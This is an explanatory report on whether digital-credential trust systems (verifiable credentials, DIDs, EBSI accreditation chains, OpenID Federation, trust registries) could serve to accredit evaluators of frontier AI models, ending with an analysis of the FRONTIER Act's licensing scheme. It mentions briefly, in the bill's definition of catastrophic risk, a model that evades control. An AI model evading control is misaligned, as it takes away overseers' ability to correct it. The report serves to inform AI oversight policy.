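# Issuer trust in decentralized identity as a model for certifying frontier AI: revocation, issuer compromise and the single point of trust

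## Background: credentials, issuers and evaluators of AI models

Decentralized identity is a group of technical standards for digital credentials, such as degrees, licences and permits, that anyone can check without contacting the issuer. A recognised body signs a statement, and strangers rely on it. The standards were designed for people, companies and goods, but governments, customers and insurers now want something similar for artificial intelligence, with outside experts examining the most capable models and vouching for what they find. How similar the two are depends on what a signature proves and what happens when the issuer fails.

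### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers linked by a mathematical relation. The issuer keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. To sign a document, the issuer runs an algorithm on the document and the signing key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone can then run a second algorithm on the document, the signature and the verification key to check whether the signature is valid. If even one character of the document has changed, the check fails. Forging a signature without the signing key should take more computation than any attacker has, though this assumes, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

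*A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (Suzuki and Abe, 2026) points out that a valid signature establishes only that whoever controls the signing key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the document is true. A relying party (whoever must decide whether to act on the document) also still has to learn whose key it is.

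### A university degree, issued and checked

*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) explains the standards using the example of a university degree. The guide comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The university is the issuer, and it makes a credential, which is a set of claims about a subject. This credential contains the claim that a person named Pat is an alumnus of Example University, along with a start date and an identifier for the issuer. Pat, the holder, keeps the credential in a digital wallet and shows it to an employer, the relying party. W3C's documents call the relying party a "verifier", which can be confusing because some AI bills use the same word for the bodies that examine AI developers.

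The holder of a credential need not be its subject. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a late draft of the core standard, includes the example of a pet owner who holds a pet's credentials. Similarly, an AI model would be the subject of its certificate, and the company that built it would be the holder.

W3C defines a verifiable credential as a credential that shows tampering and whose authorship a relying party can check cryptographically. W3C uses "credential" alone for unsigned claims, but this report follows ordinary usage and uses it for signed ones. W3C adopted version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials model in May 2025 as one of seven new web standards, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

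When Pat applies for a job, the employer's software reads the issuer's identifier in the credential and uses it to find the university's verification key. It then checks the signature, the format and the dates. If the university publishes a list of withdrawn credentials, the software checks that too. The university does not have to answer any questions about Pat, or even learn that Pat has applied. Sporny and colleagues call this procedure verification, and they state explicitly that it does not assess whether the claims are true. In a separate, later step called validation, the employer applies its own rules to decide whether this claim, from this issuer, is good enough for this job.

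### What is decentralized, and what is not

The identifier in Pat's credential is usually a decentralized identifier, or DID. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) defines a DID as a globally unique and persistent identifier that needs no central registration authority. It is a line of text with three parts, such as did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The first part marks it as a DID, the second names the method for creating and looking it up, and the third is unique within that method. Software uses the DID to obtain a DID document, a small file that typically contains verification keys. Whoever controls the DID can change this file, and can prove control with a digital signature, without anyone's permission. By contrast, an outside authority assigns a passport number or an email address and can take it away.

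Three things are therefore decentralized: identifiers, storage and checking. An issuer can generate its own identifiers. Pat's wallet holds the degree, and the records that link identifiers to keys may sit on a distributed ledger, a peer-to-peer network or an ordinary database. Anyone with the verification key can check the credential. This decentralization is more a design aim than a guarantee, since Sporny and colleagues allow implementers to build DIDs on top of identifiers from centralized systems.

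Anyone can generate a DID, adopt the name Example University and sign a degree for Pat, and every cryptographic check will succeed. The checks therefore don't establish whether an employer should trust the issuer. The DID standard's stated goal is to remove central authorities and single points of failure "in identifier management", which does not include deciding whom to trust. In the credential standard, Sporny and colleagues also leave out of scope which issuers to trust, and for what. An employer may rely on reputation, common membership of a community, or a trust registry, which is a published list of authorised issuers. Johnson Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues (2026) want to standardise such lists in *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9*. Suzuki and Abe go further and treat trust as an act of acceptance that no one can derive from the computation.

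Belief is also decentralized in a sense, since each employer may choose whom to believe. But once an employer has chosen, it depends on one institution for the truth of the claim. Pat's degree is only as reliable as the university's examiners, even if ten thousand computers can check it.

### Frontier models and the demand for outside assessment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. An unchanged model can therefore stop qualifying as the state of the art advances.

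Brundage and colleagues begin their case for outside assessment with a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also gains from releasing it early, and its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their questions or sign off too soon. Publishing more information would only partly help, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Few of the hospitals, banks or ministries that buy access to a model could examine it themselves, so a shared assessment would spare each of them the attempt. As evidence that outsiders find problems, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

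That evidence is good support for the claim that outside review is useful to the developer. It is weaker support for the claim that strangers could rely on the reviewer's verdict, which is what matters for certificates. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the paper is to some extent arguing for the value of their own work.

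On 3 December 2026, Trump administration officials met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

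### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

"Auditor" is an imprecise word for such a body because it can cover four activities that are easy to confuse. The example of the university helps to distinguish them.

Testing means giving a model tasks under known conditions and recording what it does. The result is a measurement, such as how often the model helps with a request to attack a computer network. In the university example, testing corresponds to Pat's examination.

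Auditing has a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor of an AI developer might read internal test results, interview staff and ask who can overrule the safety team. The auditor is like an inspector who checks how a department sets and marks its examinations.

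Certification turns findings into a formal statement that a model or its developer meets a stated standard. A test can produce a number and an audit can produce a long report with many reservations, but a certificate has to state a conclusion that a relying party can act on. This step is optional, since a company could hire an auditor, receive a confidential report and never hold a certificate.

An accreditor decides whether an evaluator, the outside body that does the testing or auditing, is competent and independent enough to do the work, as a public authority decides which universities may grant degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The latter is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United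 States.

The vocabulary is not settled. The "tiered certifications" in Brundage and colleagues' accreditation programme would apply to auditors, not models. "Verification" is more confusing because Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, whereas in the identity standards it means confirming who made the claim and that it is still current, not that it is true. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake a valid signature for a finding that the claim is true.

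### Two ways for an issuer to fail

Suppose a false medical degree carries a valid signature from Example University. One possible cause is key compromise, which means that someone other than the issuer can sign in the issuer's name. Perhaps a thief copied the university's signing key and used it to sign a degree for someone who never enrolled. Another is unreliable judgement, which means that the issuer's signature is authentic but its assessment is wrong, perhaps because the examiners were careless or bribed. The employer's software accepts the degree in both cases because the signature is valid.

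The theft of a university's signing key and the sale of its degrees call for different responses. After a theft, the university shares everyone else's interest in repairing the damage. It knows whom it examined, so it can replace the key, disown the thief's degrees and sign the genuine ones again. Its account of who passed is as reliable as before. After a sale of degrees, a new key changes nothing, because the same examiners would use it. Honest graduates also suffer, since nothing in a credential distinguishes an earned degree from a bought one. The university is best placed to tell them apart, but it has a strong incentive to keep quiet, and others have little reason to believe it.

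In Suzuki and Abe's terms, theft of an issuer's key breaks the assumption that whoever controls the key is the issuer. With a bought degree, that assumption still holds, and the problem lies entirely in the later decision to accept the claim.

The same distinction applies to certificates for AI models. A thief with an evaluator's key could certify a model that nobody had tested. An unreliable evaluator might let the developer choose the tests, or judge a client leniently because it needs the fees. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. These measures guard against unreliable judgement but would not stop someone who had stolen an evaluator's key.

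The identity standards are better equipped to handle compromised keys than an issuer that examines models badly. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide to the current family of specifications, lists one specification meant to protect credentials already in circulation if the keys behind them prove vulnerable, for example to future quantum computers. A mathematical advance could also compromise keys without anyone stealing them. The White House addressed this concern in its statement of 3 December, which, according to The Jerusalem Post, repeated the government's view that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat". For an issuer that examines badly, the closest specification is a format in which others can publish whom they recognise. The format can carry a judgement about the issuer,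 but someone else has to make that judgement.

Some cases fall between key theft and unreliable judgement. An employee who signs false certificates with the real key, against instructions, misuses the key as a thief would but is also part of the issuer. An issuer that loses its key through carelessness gives some reason to doubt its care in other things. One wrong certificate does not make an evaluator unreliable, since even a careful evaluator occasionally certifies a model that should have failed. Unreliable judgement is a flaw in how the issuer makes its assessments, and it usually takes more than one assessment to reveal it.

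### The argument in seven premises

Applied to AI, the identity model would work roughly as follows. An accreditor authorises evaluators and publishes a list of them. An authorised evaluator examines a frontier model or its developer and signs a certificate. The developer holds the certificate and shows it to a regulator, customer or insurer, who checks the signature, looks up the evaluator and decides whether to rely on the certificate. The argument that these parties could reasonably rely on such certificates has seven premises.

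1. **Authority.** Some body can grant evaluators the authority to certify, and relying parties can look up who has it.
2. **Knowledge.** The issuer is in a position to know what it certifies. A university sets and marks its own examinations; an evaluator would need comparable sight of the model and of the company behind it.
3. **Identity of the object.** Relying parties can tell which thing the certificate is about, and that thing stays the same for as long as they rely on the certificate.
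4. **Correction.** When someone steals a signing key, or a certificate goes out of date, the issuer can put the matter right and relying parties will learn of it.
5. **Discovery.** If an issuer's judgement is unreliable, someone will find out.
6. **Removal.** The accreditor can then withdraw the issuer's authority, with an orderly outcome for the certificates it has already signed and for those who depend on them.
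7. **No single point of trust.** No one body, whether evaluator, accreditor or keeper of the list, can defeat the scheme by failing alone.

If all seven hold, a regulator or an insurer can treat a certificate about a frontier model much as an employer treats Pat's degree.

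## How a relying party decides that an issuer has authority

A valid signature on a certificate shows who signed it, but not that the signer had the authority to issue it. If a hospital's payroll office signs a medical degree with its own genuine key, the signature check succeeds, but the degree is still worthless because the office has no authority to grant degrees. The relying party therefore has to establish the issuer's authority from a source other than the signature.

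According to *The Role of Verifiable Data Registries in the Verifiable Credential Ecosystem*, a paper from Austria's Secure Information Technology Center (A-SIT), the relying party must find out whether the issuer is trusted for the specific type of credential and field. Suzuki and Abe describe an older version of Open Badges, a format for digital badges, that defined no shared list of issuers. Software therefore relied on the issuer's web certificate, the file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website. A web certificate shows that the issuer controls a web address, but not that it has the right to award qualifications.

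### Four ways to supply entitlement

A relying party can keep its own list of issuers that it has vetted. It then depends on nobody else, but every relying party has to do its own vetting. If 200 insurers, hospitals and agencies each vet 10 evaluators, they carry out 2,000 vettings in total. For university diplomas, EBSI's *Building trusted digital credentials through shared trust infrastructure* (2026) estimates that a relying party that contacted issuers directly could need hundreds or thousands of separate connections. Frontier AI would require fewer, since few organisations can examine such models, and an insurer could easily maintain a list of ten names. It would be harder to judge whether any of the ten is competent, because few insurers employ anyone who could tell.

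A central trust registry moves the vetting to one body, which vets each issuer once and publishes the result, so 10 vettings replace the 2,000. *Issuer Identity Registry Research Report* (Kitchens, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes two prototype registries for education credentials. The owner of each registry signs its records and serves as the trust anchor, the party that relying parties trust as a starting point. These registries confirm that an identifier belongs to, say, Example University, but they do not cover whether anyone has accredited the university. A relying party that treated a listing as proof of authority could accept a medical degree issued by a payroll office.

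A chain of accreditations divides the vetting among several bodies. A top body authorises accreditors, the accreditors authorise issuers, and each body records what the ones it authorises may do. The relying party needs to accept only the top body in advance, because signed documents connect that body to every issuer below it.

Issuers can also recognise each other. Evaluator A might publish a signed statement that it accepts evaluator B's cybersecurity tests, which gives anyone who already trusts A a reason to consider B. The statement is no use to a relying party that trusts neither, since two fraudulent evaluators could also vouch for each other. A relying party that trusts A should still be careful. Suzuki and Abe warn against assuming that trust passes from one scheme to the next, and A may have accepted B's work for a purpose that matters little to an insurer.

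### The accreditation chain in EBSI

The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) is a shared ledger on which organisations record their identifiers, verification keys and accreditations. According to EBSI's *Verifiable records & proofs*, ten EU member states belong to Europeum-EDIC, a consortium formed to operate and extend trusted digital infrastructure.

An EBSI chain has three roles. A root accreditation organisation governs the whole chain, an accreditation organisation governs a segment of it, and a trusted issuer signs the credentials that people use. In EBSI's example, an education ministry is the root, a national agency for higher education is the accreditation organisation, and universities are the issuers.

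EBSI's *Build Trusted Issuer solutions* describes how a university would join the chain. The university generates its own identifier and asks a body already in the chain for permission to register it. This permission does not let the university issue anything. The university then obtains an accreditation, a signed credential that names the types of credential it may issue, and records the accreditation in a public registry.

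According to EBSI's *Build Root Trusted Accreditation Organisation solutions*, the root has full control of the chain and can accredit any organisation, including itself, and revoke the accreditation of anyone in the chain. An accreditation organisation can revoke only the accreditations it granted, and an issuer can sign only the types of credential its accreditation names.

Authority can only narrow on the way down. EBSI's *Issuer Trust model*, a page written for future versions of the system, gives the example of a body with permission to accredit issuers of diplomas, which may pass on that permission or a part of it, but nothing more. If T stands for the set of credential types that each body may handle, the rule is

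T(issuer) ⊆ T(accreditation organisation) ⊆ T(root),

and a credential is in order only if its type belongs to T(issuer). Under this rule an accreditor for cybersecurity tests could not create a biosecurity evaluator, whether by mistake or as a favour. The check would fail one link further up.

The check starts from the credential, which contains links to the issuer's accreditation and to the root's authorisation. The relying party's software fetches the issuer's accreditation from the registry and confirms that nobody has revoked it. It compares the credential's type and data format with those the accreditation permits, and checks the jurisdiction. It then moves up one level at a time, fetching each body's accreditation and repeating the comparison, until it reaches the root. The relying party still has to decide whether this root, its policy and its legal basis suit the purpose.

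EBSI's *Introduction to Trust Chains* describes two coexisting methods for checking a trust chain. The relying party checks every link for credentials in the newer W3C data model, but only the issuer's own accreditation for those in the older model, because the registry's program already enforced the rest of the chain when it recorded each accreditation. The second method takes less work, but the relying party must also trust the program.

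A complete chain can also look stronger than it is. One organisation may hold all three roles, so three links do not imply three independent judgements. An accredited issuer may sign credentials that are outside the chain and do not refer to an accreditation. An AI evaluator could therefore use the same identity to sign an accredited certificate and a private consultancy report.

### Recognition credentials

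The March 2026 report by Johnson Jeyakumar and colleagues, published by a W3C community group, defines a credential that any government, company or individual can use to recognise others. The credential is a signed document that lists the recognised parties and describes what each is recognised to do. An entry can name the action (such as issuing credentials), the body that granted the recognition, and a data format that the resulting credentials must match. The whole document can have start and end dates. In one example, a learning commission recognises a university to issue bachelor's degrees and a community college to issue associate degrees.

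A graduate can present the recognition credential with the degree, so the employer does not need to contact anyone. The document can also point to an existing list, such as an EU trusted list.

The learning-commission examples name the commission as the issuer, but the signature refers to a key belonging to an accreditor's address. This is probably a drafting error, but it shows why a relying party has to check separately that the key belongs to the named issuer.

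Since anyone can recognise anyone, a fraudster can sign a list of fraudulent issuers. Johnson Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that a single unvetted list, shared widely, could mislead many parties, and that another party's acceptance of a list is no evidence that it is sound. The format moves the trust decision from the issuer to the recogniser, and each relying party has to do its own vetting of the recogniser. This helps if there are a thousand issuers and three recognisers, but the gain is small for ten evaluators. The specification is also experimental, is not on the path to becoming a W3C standard and is, by its own description, "not fit for production deployment".

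### EU trusted lists, OpenID Federation and a common query

Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a national supervisory body grants and withdraws a provider's "qualified" status, and each member state publishes a signed trusted list. According to *EU Trust Lists*, a guide by the software vendor walt.id, an entry states the type and status of each of a provider's services, so a provider can have authority for one service and not for another. The 2024 revision of the regulation added new types, including qualified electronic attestations of attributes, which are signed statements about someone's characteristics or entitlements. Absence from a trusted list does not prove fraud, because providers without qualified status may also issue attestations. Suzuki and Abe note that these providers have to register nationally, but that their keys do not automatically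 appear on the lists.

OpenID Federation comes from online logins, where a university's login service and another institution's website need to recognise each other. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of signed statements. Each member publishes a statement about itself, the body above it signs a statement about that member, and so on up to a trust anchor. Bodies higher up can limit the length of the chain and the names and roles of the members below. If a relying party finds several valid chains, it chooses among them by its own rules.

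Every statement in the chain has an expiry date, and the chain expires when the first statement does. If three statements have 30 days, 7 days and 1 day left, the chain is valid for 1 day. The specification defines no revocation process because participants are expected to check again often, but a federation may add its own.

The part of OpenID Federation closest to AI certification is the trust mark, a signed statement that a member meets a defined set of requirements. Hedberg and colleagues compare it to vehicle inspection, which a government requires but commercial garages carry out. The owner of the mark signs a delegation that names the inspector and the type of mark, and software rejects a mark whose type differs from the one in the delegation. An accreditor could similarly own a "cybersecurity test" mark and delegate it to selected evaluators. Hedberg and colleagues say that confidence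 based on past performance or security practices is largely beyond the scope of their specification, so it can establish that a garage has permission to inspect cars but not that it inspects them properly.

Trust over IP (ToIP), a group that writes specifications for digital trust, has published a protocol that gives relying parties a common way to query registries. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP Announces Public Review 02 of the Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP)* describes the protocol's two queries. A relying party uses the authorisation query to find out whether an authority has authorised a given body to take a given action on a given resource, for example to issue cybersecurity certificates. It uses the recognition query to find out whether one authority recognises another as governing that action. Ayra's guide for implementers describes the protocol as a bridge between systems such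 as EBSI and OpenID Federation, not a replacement for them. The approved version, ToIP's *Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (2026), defers delegation queries to a later version, so a relying party that wants to follow delegated authority has to use the underlying system.

| System | Who decides on entry | What sets the scope | Who removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying party's own list | The relying party | The relying party | The relying party |
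| EU trusted lists | National supervisory body | Type of trust service | National supervisory body |
| EBSI chain | EBSI Support Office for roots; root or accreditation organisation for the rest | Credential types and jurisdiction in each accreditation | The root, for anyone in the chain; an accreditation organisation, for those it accredited |
| OpenID Federation | Trust anchor or intermediate body | Limits on chain length, names and roles; types of trust mark | The body above, by letting its statement expire, or under the federation's own rules |
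| Recognition credentials | Whoever signs the recognition | Named action and data format | The signer, by revocation or expiry |
| ToIP query protocol | The authority behind the registry | Action and resource named in the query | The same authority |

### The registry operator's power over entry

EBSI says that public authorities, regulators and accreditation bodies decide which organisations deserve trust, and that its infrastructure does not. This describes universities more accurately than roots. According to EBSI's instructions, an organisation that wants to become a root has to apply to the EBSI Support Office, which analyses the signed application and decides whether to admit the organisation. Technical onboarding starts only after approval. An education ministry with full legal authority over diplomas therefore cannot anchor a chain of trust until the Support Office agrees. The office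 may treat approval as a formality, but it has the power to refuse or delay it.

The power to decide which AI evaluators are listed would be worth a lot of money, because there would be few places and each would bring the right to sell certificates that customers need. *Governance Framework for Issuer Identity Registries* (Kitchens, Lemoie and Schwartz, 2025) lists the policies that a registry operator should publish, including how it checks an applicant's identity and legitimacy, how long this takes, what it charges, how often it reviews entries, how it settles disputes and when it removes an issuer. An operator could also use several of these policies to keep an applicant out without formally refusing them, for example by charging a high fee or leaving an application unanswered for a year.

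One protection is to separate the body that makes the rules from the body that runs the registry. LF Decentralized Trust's *Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) V2.0 Now Open for Public Review* lists this separation among the features of the 2025 draft. The separation helps only if the operator must list everyone the rule-making body approves, and it doesn't stop that body from favouring its friends. A deadline for decisions and a right to appeal to someone else would probably protect applicants better than any technical design.

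### The checking procedure

The checks that A-SIT and EBSI list can be combined into one procedure. For a certificate about an AI model, the relying party would take six steps:

1. Check the signature. It must match the certificate exactly, which rules out any later change.
2. Check the key. It must belong to the evaluator that the certificate names.
3. Check authority for this type of claim. Starting from a root or accreditor that the relying party accepts, every accreditation down to the evaluator must cover this type of claim.
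4. Check authority on this date. Every accreditation must have been in force when the evaluator signed.
5. Check status. The certificate must not have expired, and the evaluator must not have withdrawn or suspended it.
6. Apply the relying party's own policy. The certificate must be good enough for the decision at hand.

Software can carry out all six once someone has chosen the roots in step 3 and written the policy in step 6.

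Step 4 is harder than it looks because the systems above mostly check current status. EBSI's procedure checks whether an accreditation is revoked now, and OpenID Federation checks whether each statement is still unexpired. Neither check establishes what an evaluator was entitled to do last September. To establish that, the registry would need a dated history. Hedberg and colleagues provide part of that history with a published record of old keys, so that archived results can still be checked after the keys change.

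### Model M, version 3

Suppose a company holds two certificates for version 3 of Model M, both signed on 14 September 2026 by Alder Testing, an invented evaluator. One states that the model passed a cybersecurity test, and the other that it gives no meaningful help with making biological weapons. A national accreditor has authorised Alder to certify only cybersecurity tests, from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. On 1 December 2026, an insurer that accepts this accreditor checks both certificates.

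| Step | Cybersecurity certificate | Biosecurity certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Valid | Valid |
| 2. Key | Belongs to Alder | Belongs to Alder |
| 3. Authority for this type of claim | Alder's accreditation covers it | **Fails:** no accreditation covers it |
| 4. Authority on this date | In force on 14 September | Not reached |
| 5. Status | Not expired, withdrawn or suspended | Not reached |
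| 6. Insurer's policy (at most six months old) | 78 days old, so accepted | Not reached |

The biosecurity claim fails at step 3, so the insurer has no accreditor's assurance that Alder's biologists are competent, and should give the document the same weight as any consultant's report. The claim may still be true, and the biologists may be excellent. The cybersecurity certificate passes all six steps, but this does not show that Alder tested the model well.

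The procedure caught the problem because Alder labelled its claim honestly. If Alder had instead put the sentence about biological weapons in a comments field of the cybersecurity certificate, the type and format would have matched the accreditation, every step would have succeeded, and a hurried reader would have seen a biosecurity claim under an accredited signature. Suzuki and Abe treat the interpretation of a claim as a separate layer between checking the signature and deciding whether to accept the claim. Interpretation depends on a vocabulary that issuers and relying parties share, so a limit on scope is only as precise as that vocabulary. An accreditor of AI evaluators would need narrowly defined claim types, and would have to forbid free text or state that the accreditation does not cover it.

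### Can a relying party hand over the decision?

Suzuki and Abe's model starts from the relying party rather than, as is more common, the issuer. They write the decision to accept a credential as D(E, A, R, P), where E is the computational evidence, A the assumptions, R the rules of inference and P the relying party's policy. For the insurer, E includes Alder's signature and the accreditation record. A includes the propositions that Alder alone controls its key and that the accreditor's list is genuine, neither of which computation can settle. R includes the rule that authority can only narrow, and P includes the six-month limit.

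The same four inputs always give the same decision, so when a decision turns out badly, someone can determine whether the evidence or an assumption was at fault. Suzuki and Abe recommend recording each assumption with its subject, scope, date and the party responsible. If the accreditor turned out to have sold places on its list, the insurer could use these records to find every decision that relied on the list.

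The insurer can delegate most of the work by paying a service to check signatures, follow the chain and even apply the policy, but it must then also assume that the service does this correctly. According to Suzuki and Abe, the insurer cannot delegate the choice of assumptions. If someone else makes that choice, the decision is no longer the insurer's own. A registry's declaration that Alder is authorised is therefore only an input to the insurer's decision.

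This is largely a point about what acceptance means. It doesn't show that relying parties choose well, or that they ought to have a choice. The law sometimes takes the choice away. For example, EU law requires member states to recognise qualified electronic signatures based on certificates from other member states. In Suzuki and Abe's terms, the legislature has then made the decision to accept. That helps show who is responsible, but it isn't an argument against a binding list.

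For frontier AI, the case for a binding central list is fairly strong. A hospital cannot judge an evaluator of AI models. More importantly, leaving the choice to relying parties works best when they bear the harm from their own mistakes, and here they would not bear most of it. If an insurer or a customer accepts a carelessly issued biosecurity certificate, the people harmed may have no contract with either. A developer could also choose a lenient evaluator and sell to the customers who check least.

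A binding list, on the other hand, would make registration a permission to do business, and every relying party would inherit the operator's errors. A list is also hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Suzuki and Abe discuss a US registry of credential descriptions in which one organisation both declares the content and distributes it, so relying parties have no real alternative. They contrast it with the system of Kitchens and colleagues, in which the checking software consulted two registries and displayed every match.

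The two positions are easier to reconcile if relying parties must reject unlisted evaluators but need not accept every listed one. A law could impose this rule for certain decisions, such as the release of a frontier model. The public would get a minimum standard, and an insurer with doubts about Alder could still refuse it. Hospitals that cannot judge evaluators would probably accept everyone on the list, so they would depend almost entirely on the accreditor's judgment.

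## Who would authorise the evaluators of frontier models

Nobody is yet responsible for keeping an official list of evaluators for frontier AI, and an evaluator can start work without anyone's permission. Governments, companies and scholars have proposed several bodies that could grant permission. Their proposals also differ on who would choose which authorised evaluator examines a given developer, and who would pay for the work.

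### The rival answers

The simplest arrangement is to let the developer choose its evaluator, which requires no statute or new agency. The developer probably knows which of the few capable groups suits the job, and it can vet their staff before showing them trade secrets. The Trump administration and the six companies that signed its AI accord have taken this approach. But a developer can also pick the evaluator least likely to find problems, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose for that reason.

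In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators to compete for developers' business. The government would set the outcomes these regulators must work towards, such as a maximum accident rate, and each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, whereas competition would reward private regulators for finding better and cheaper methods.

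Competition could also reward leniency, because the evaluators' customers are the companies they examine. Under the proposal, the government would check whether each licensed evaluator achieves the required outcomes and withdraw its licence if it does not. That could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent enough to measure. It would work badly for AI-assisted pandemics, because careless and careful evaluators would have the same record of zero pandemics until one happened. The government would have to judge the evaluators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it is assumed to lack.

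Fathom, a US nonprofit, has promoted a version of this idea in which states license "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Others want the government to carry out the most sensitive tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security, and tests that only query the model from outside. The paper bases this division on the scale of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the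 cost of checking developers' claims. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI legislation also gives the most sensitive tests to public bodies.

This position is strongest for biological and nuclear weapons, where a good test may draw on classified knowledge. Carrying it out would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. A government may also want a model released for its own reasons, for example if its armed forces are a customer, and no accreditor can withdraw the government's authority.

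Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" could work with any of these arrangements that use private evaluators. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Listed companies fund the board through a levy, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI equivalent would therefore still let developers choose their evaluators, but would try to make that choice less dangerous. Because it would cover only a handful of developers, its inspectors could review every audit rather than a sample.

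*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could probably pay for better experts than a government agency could, but it would depend on the companies it tests for its budget unless it had another source of funding.

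### The FRONTIER Act: who needs an evaluator

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
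| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit by a third party, which needs no licence |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which documents its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough.

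Under the bill, safeguards are "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or a model that evades control. An IVO therefore has to assess benefits as well as dangers. A model expected to lead to new cancer drugs could pass with weaker safeguards than a chatbot with modest benefits, but few safety evaluators have any special skill in forecasting new drugs.

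### The licence and how to lose it

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the evaluators. Section 3(c) of the FRONTIER Act gives this official 180 days after enactment to write the rules. An applicant must submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them. The plan must also cover any subcontractors and the qualifications of the applicant's staff. The rules must provide for panels of experts on particular risks, who would advise on granting and revoking licences.

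Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Both conditions are hard to meet if read literally. An IVO would earn its fees from AI developers, so the scheme creates a financial tie to the industry. No plan for examining a company can ensure that the company's models are safe. The Under Secretary would therefore have to read both conditions generously to license anyone.

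That would stop the whole scheme, because the duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027. If the first such licence followed on 1 January 2028, a very large developer would have until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report could come six months after that.

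The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of safety;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5, which governs assessments.

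An IVO does not lose its licence over a failed model if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the model failed because the developer did not make them. This gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, but also to recommend every correction it can think of. A report with 200 recommendations protects the IVO better than one with five, but the Under Secretary would find it harder to see which ones matter.

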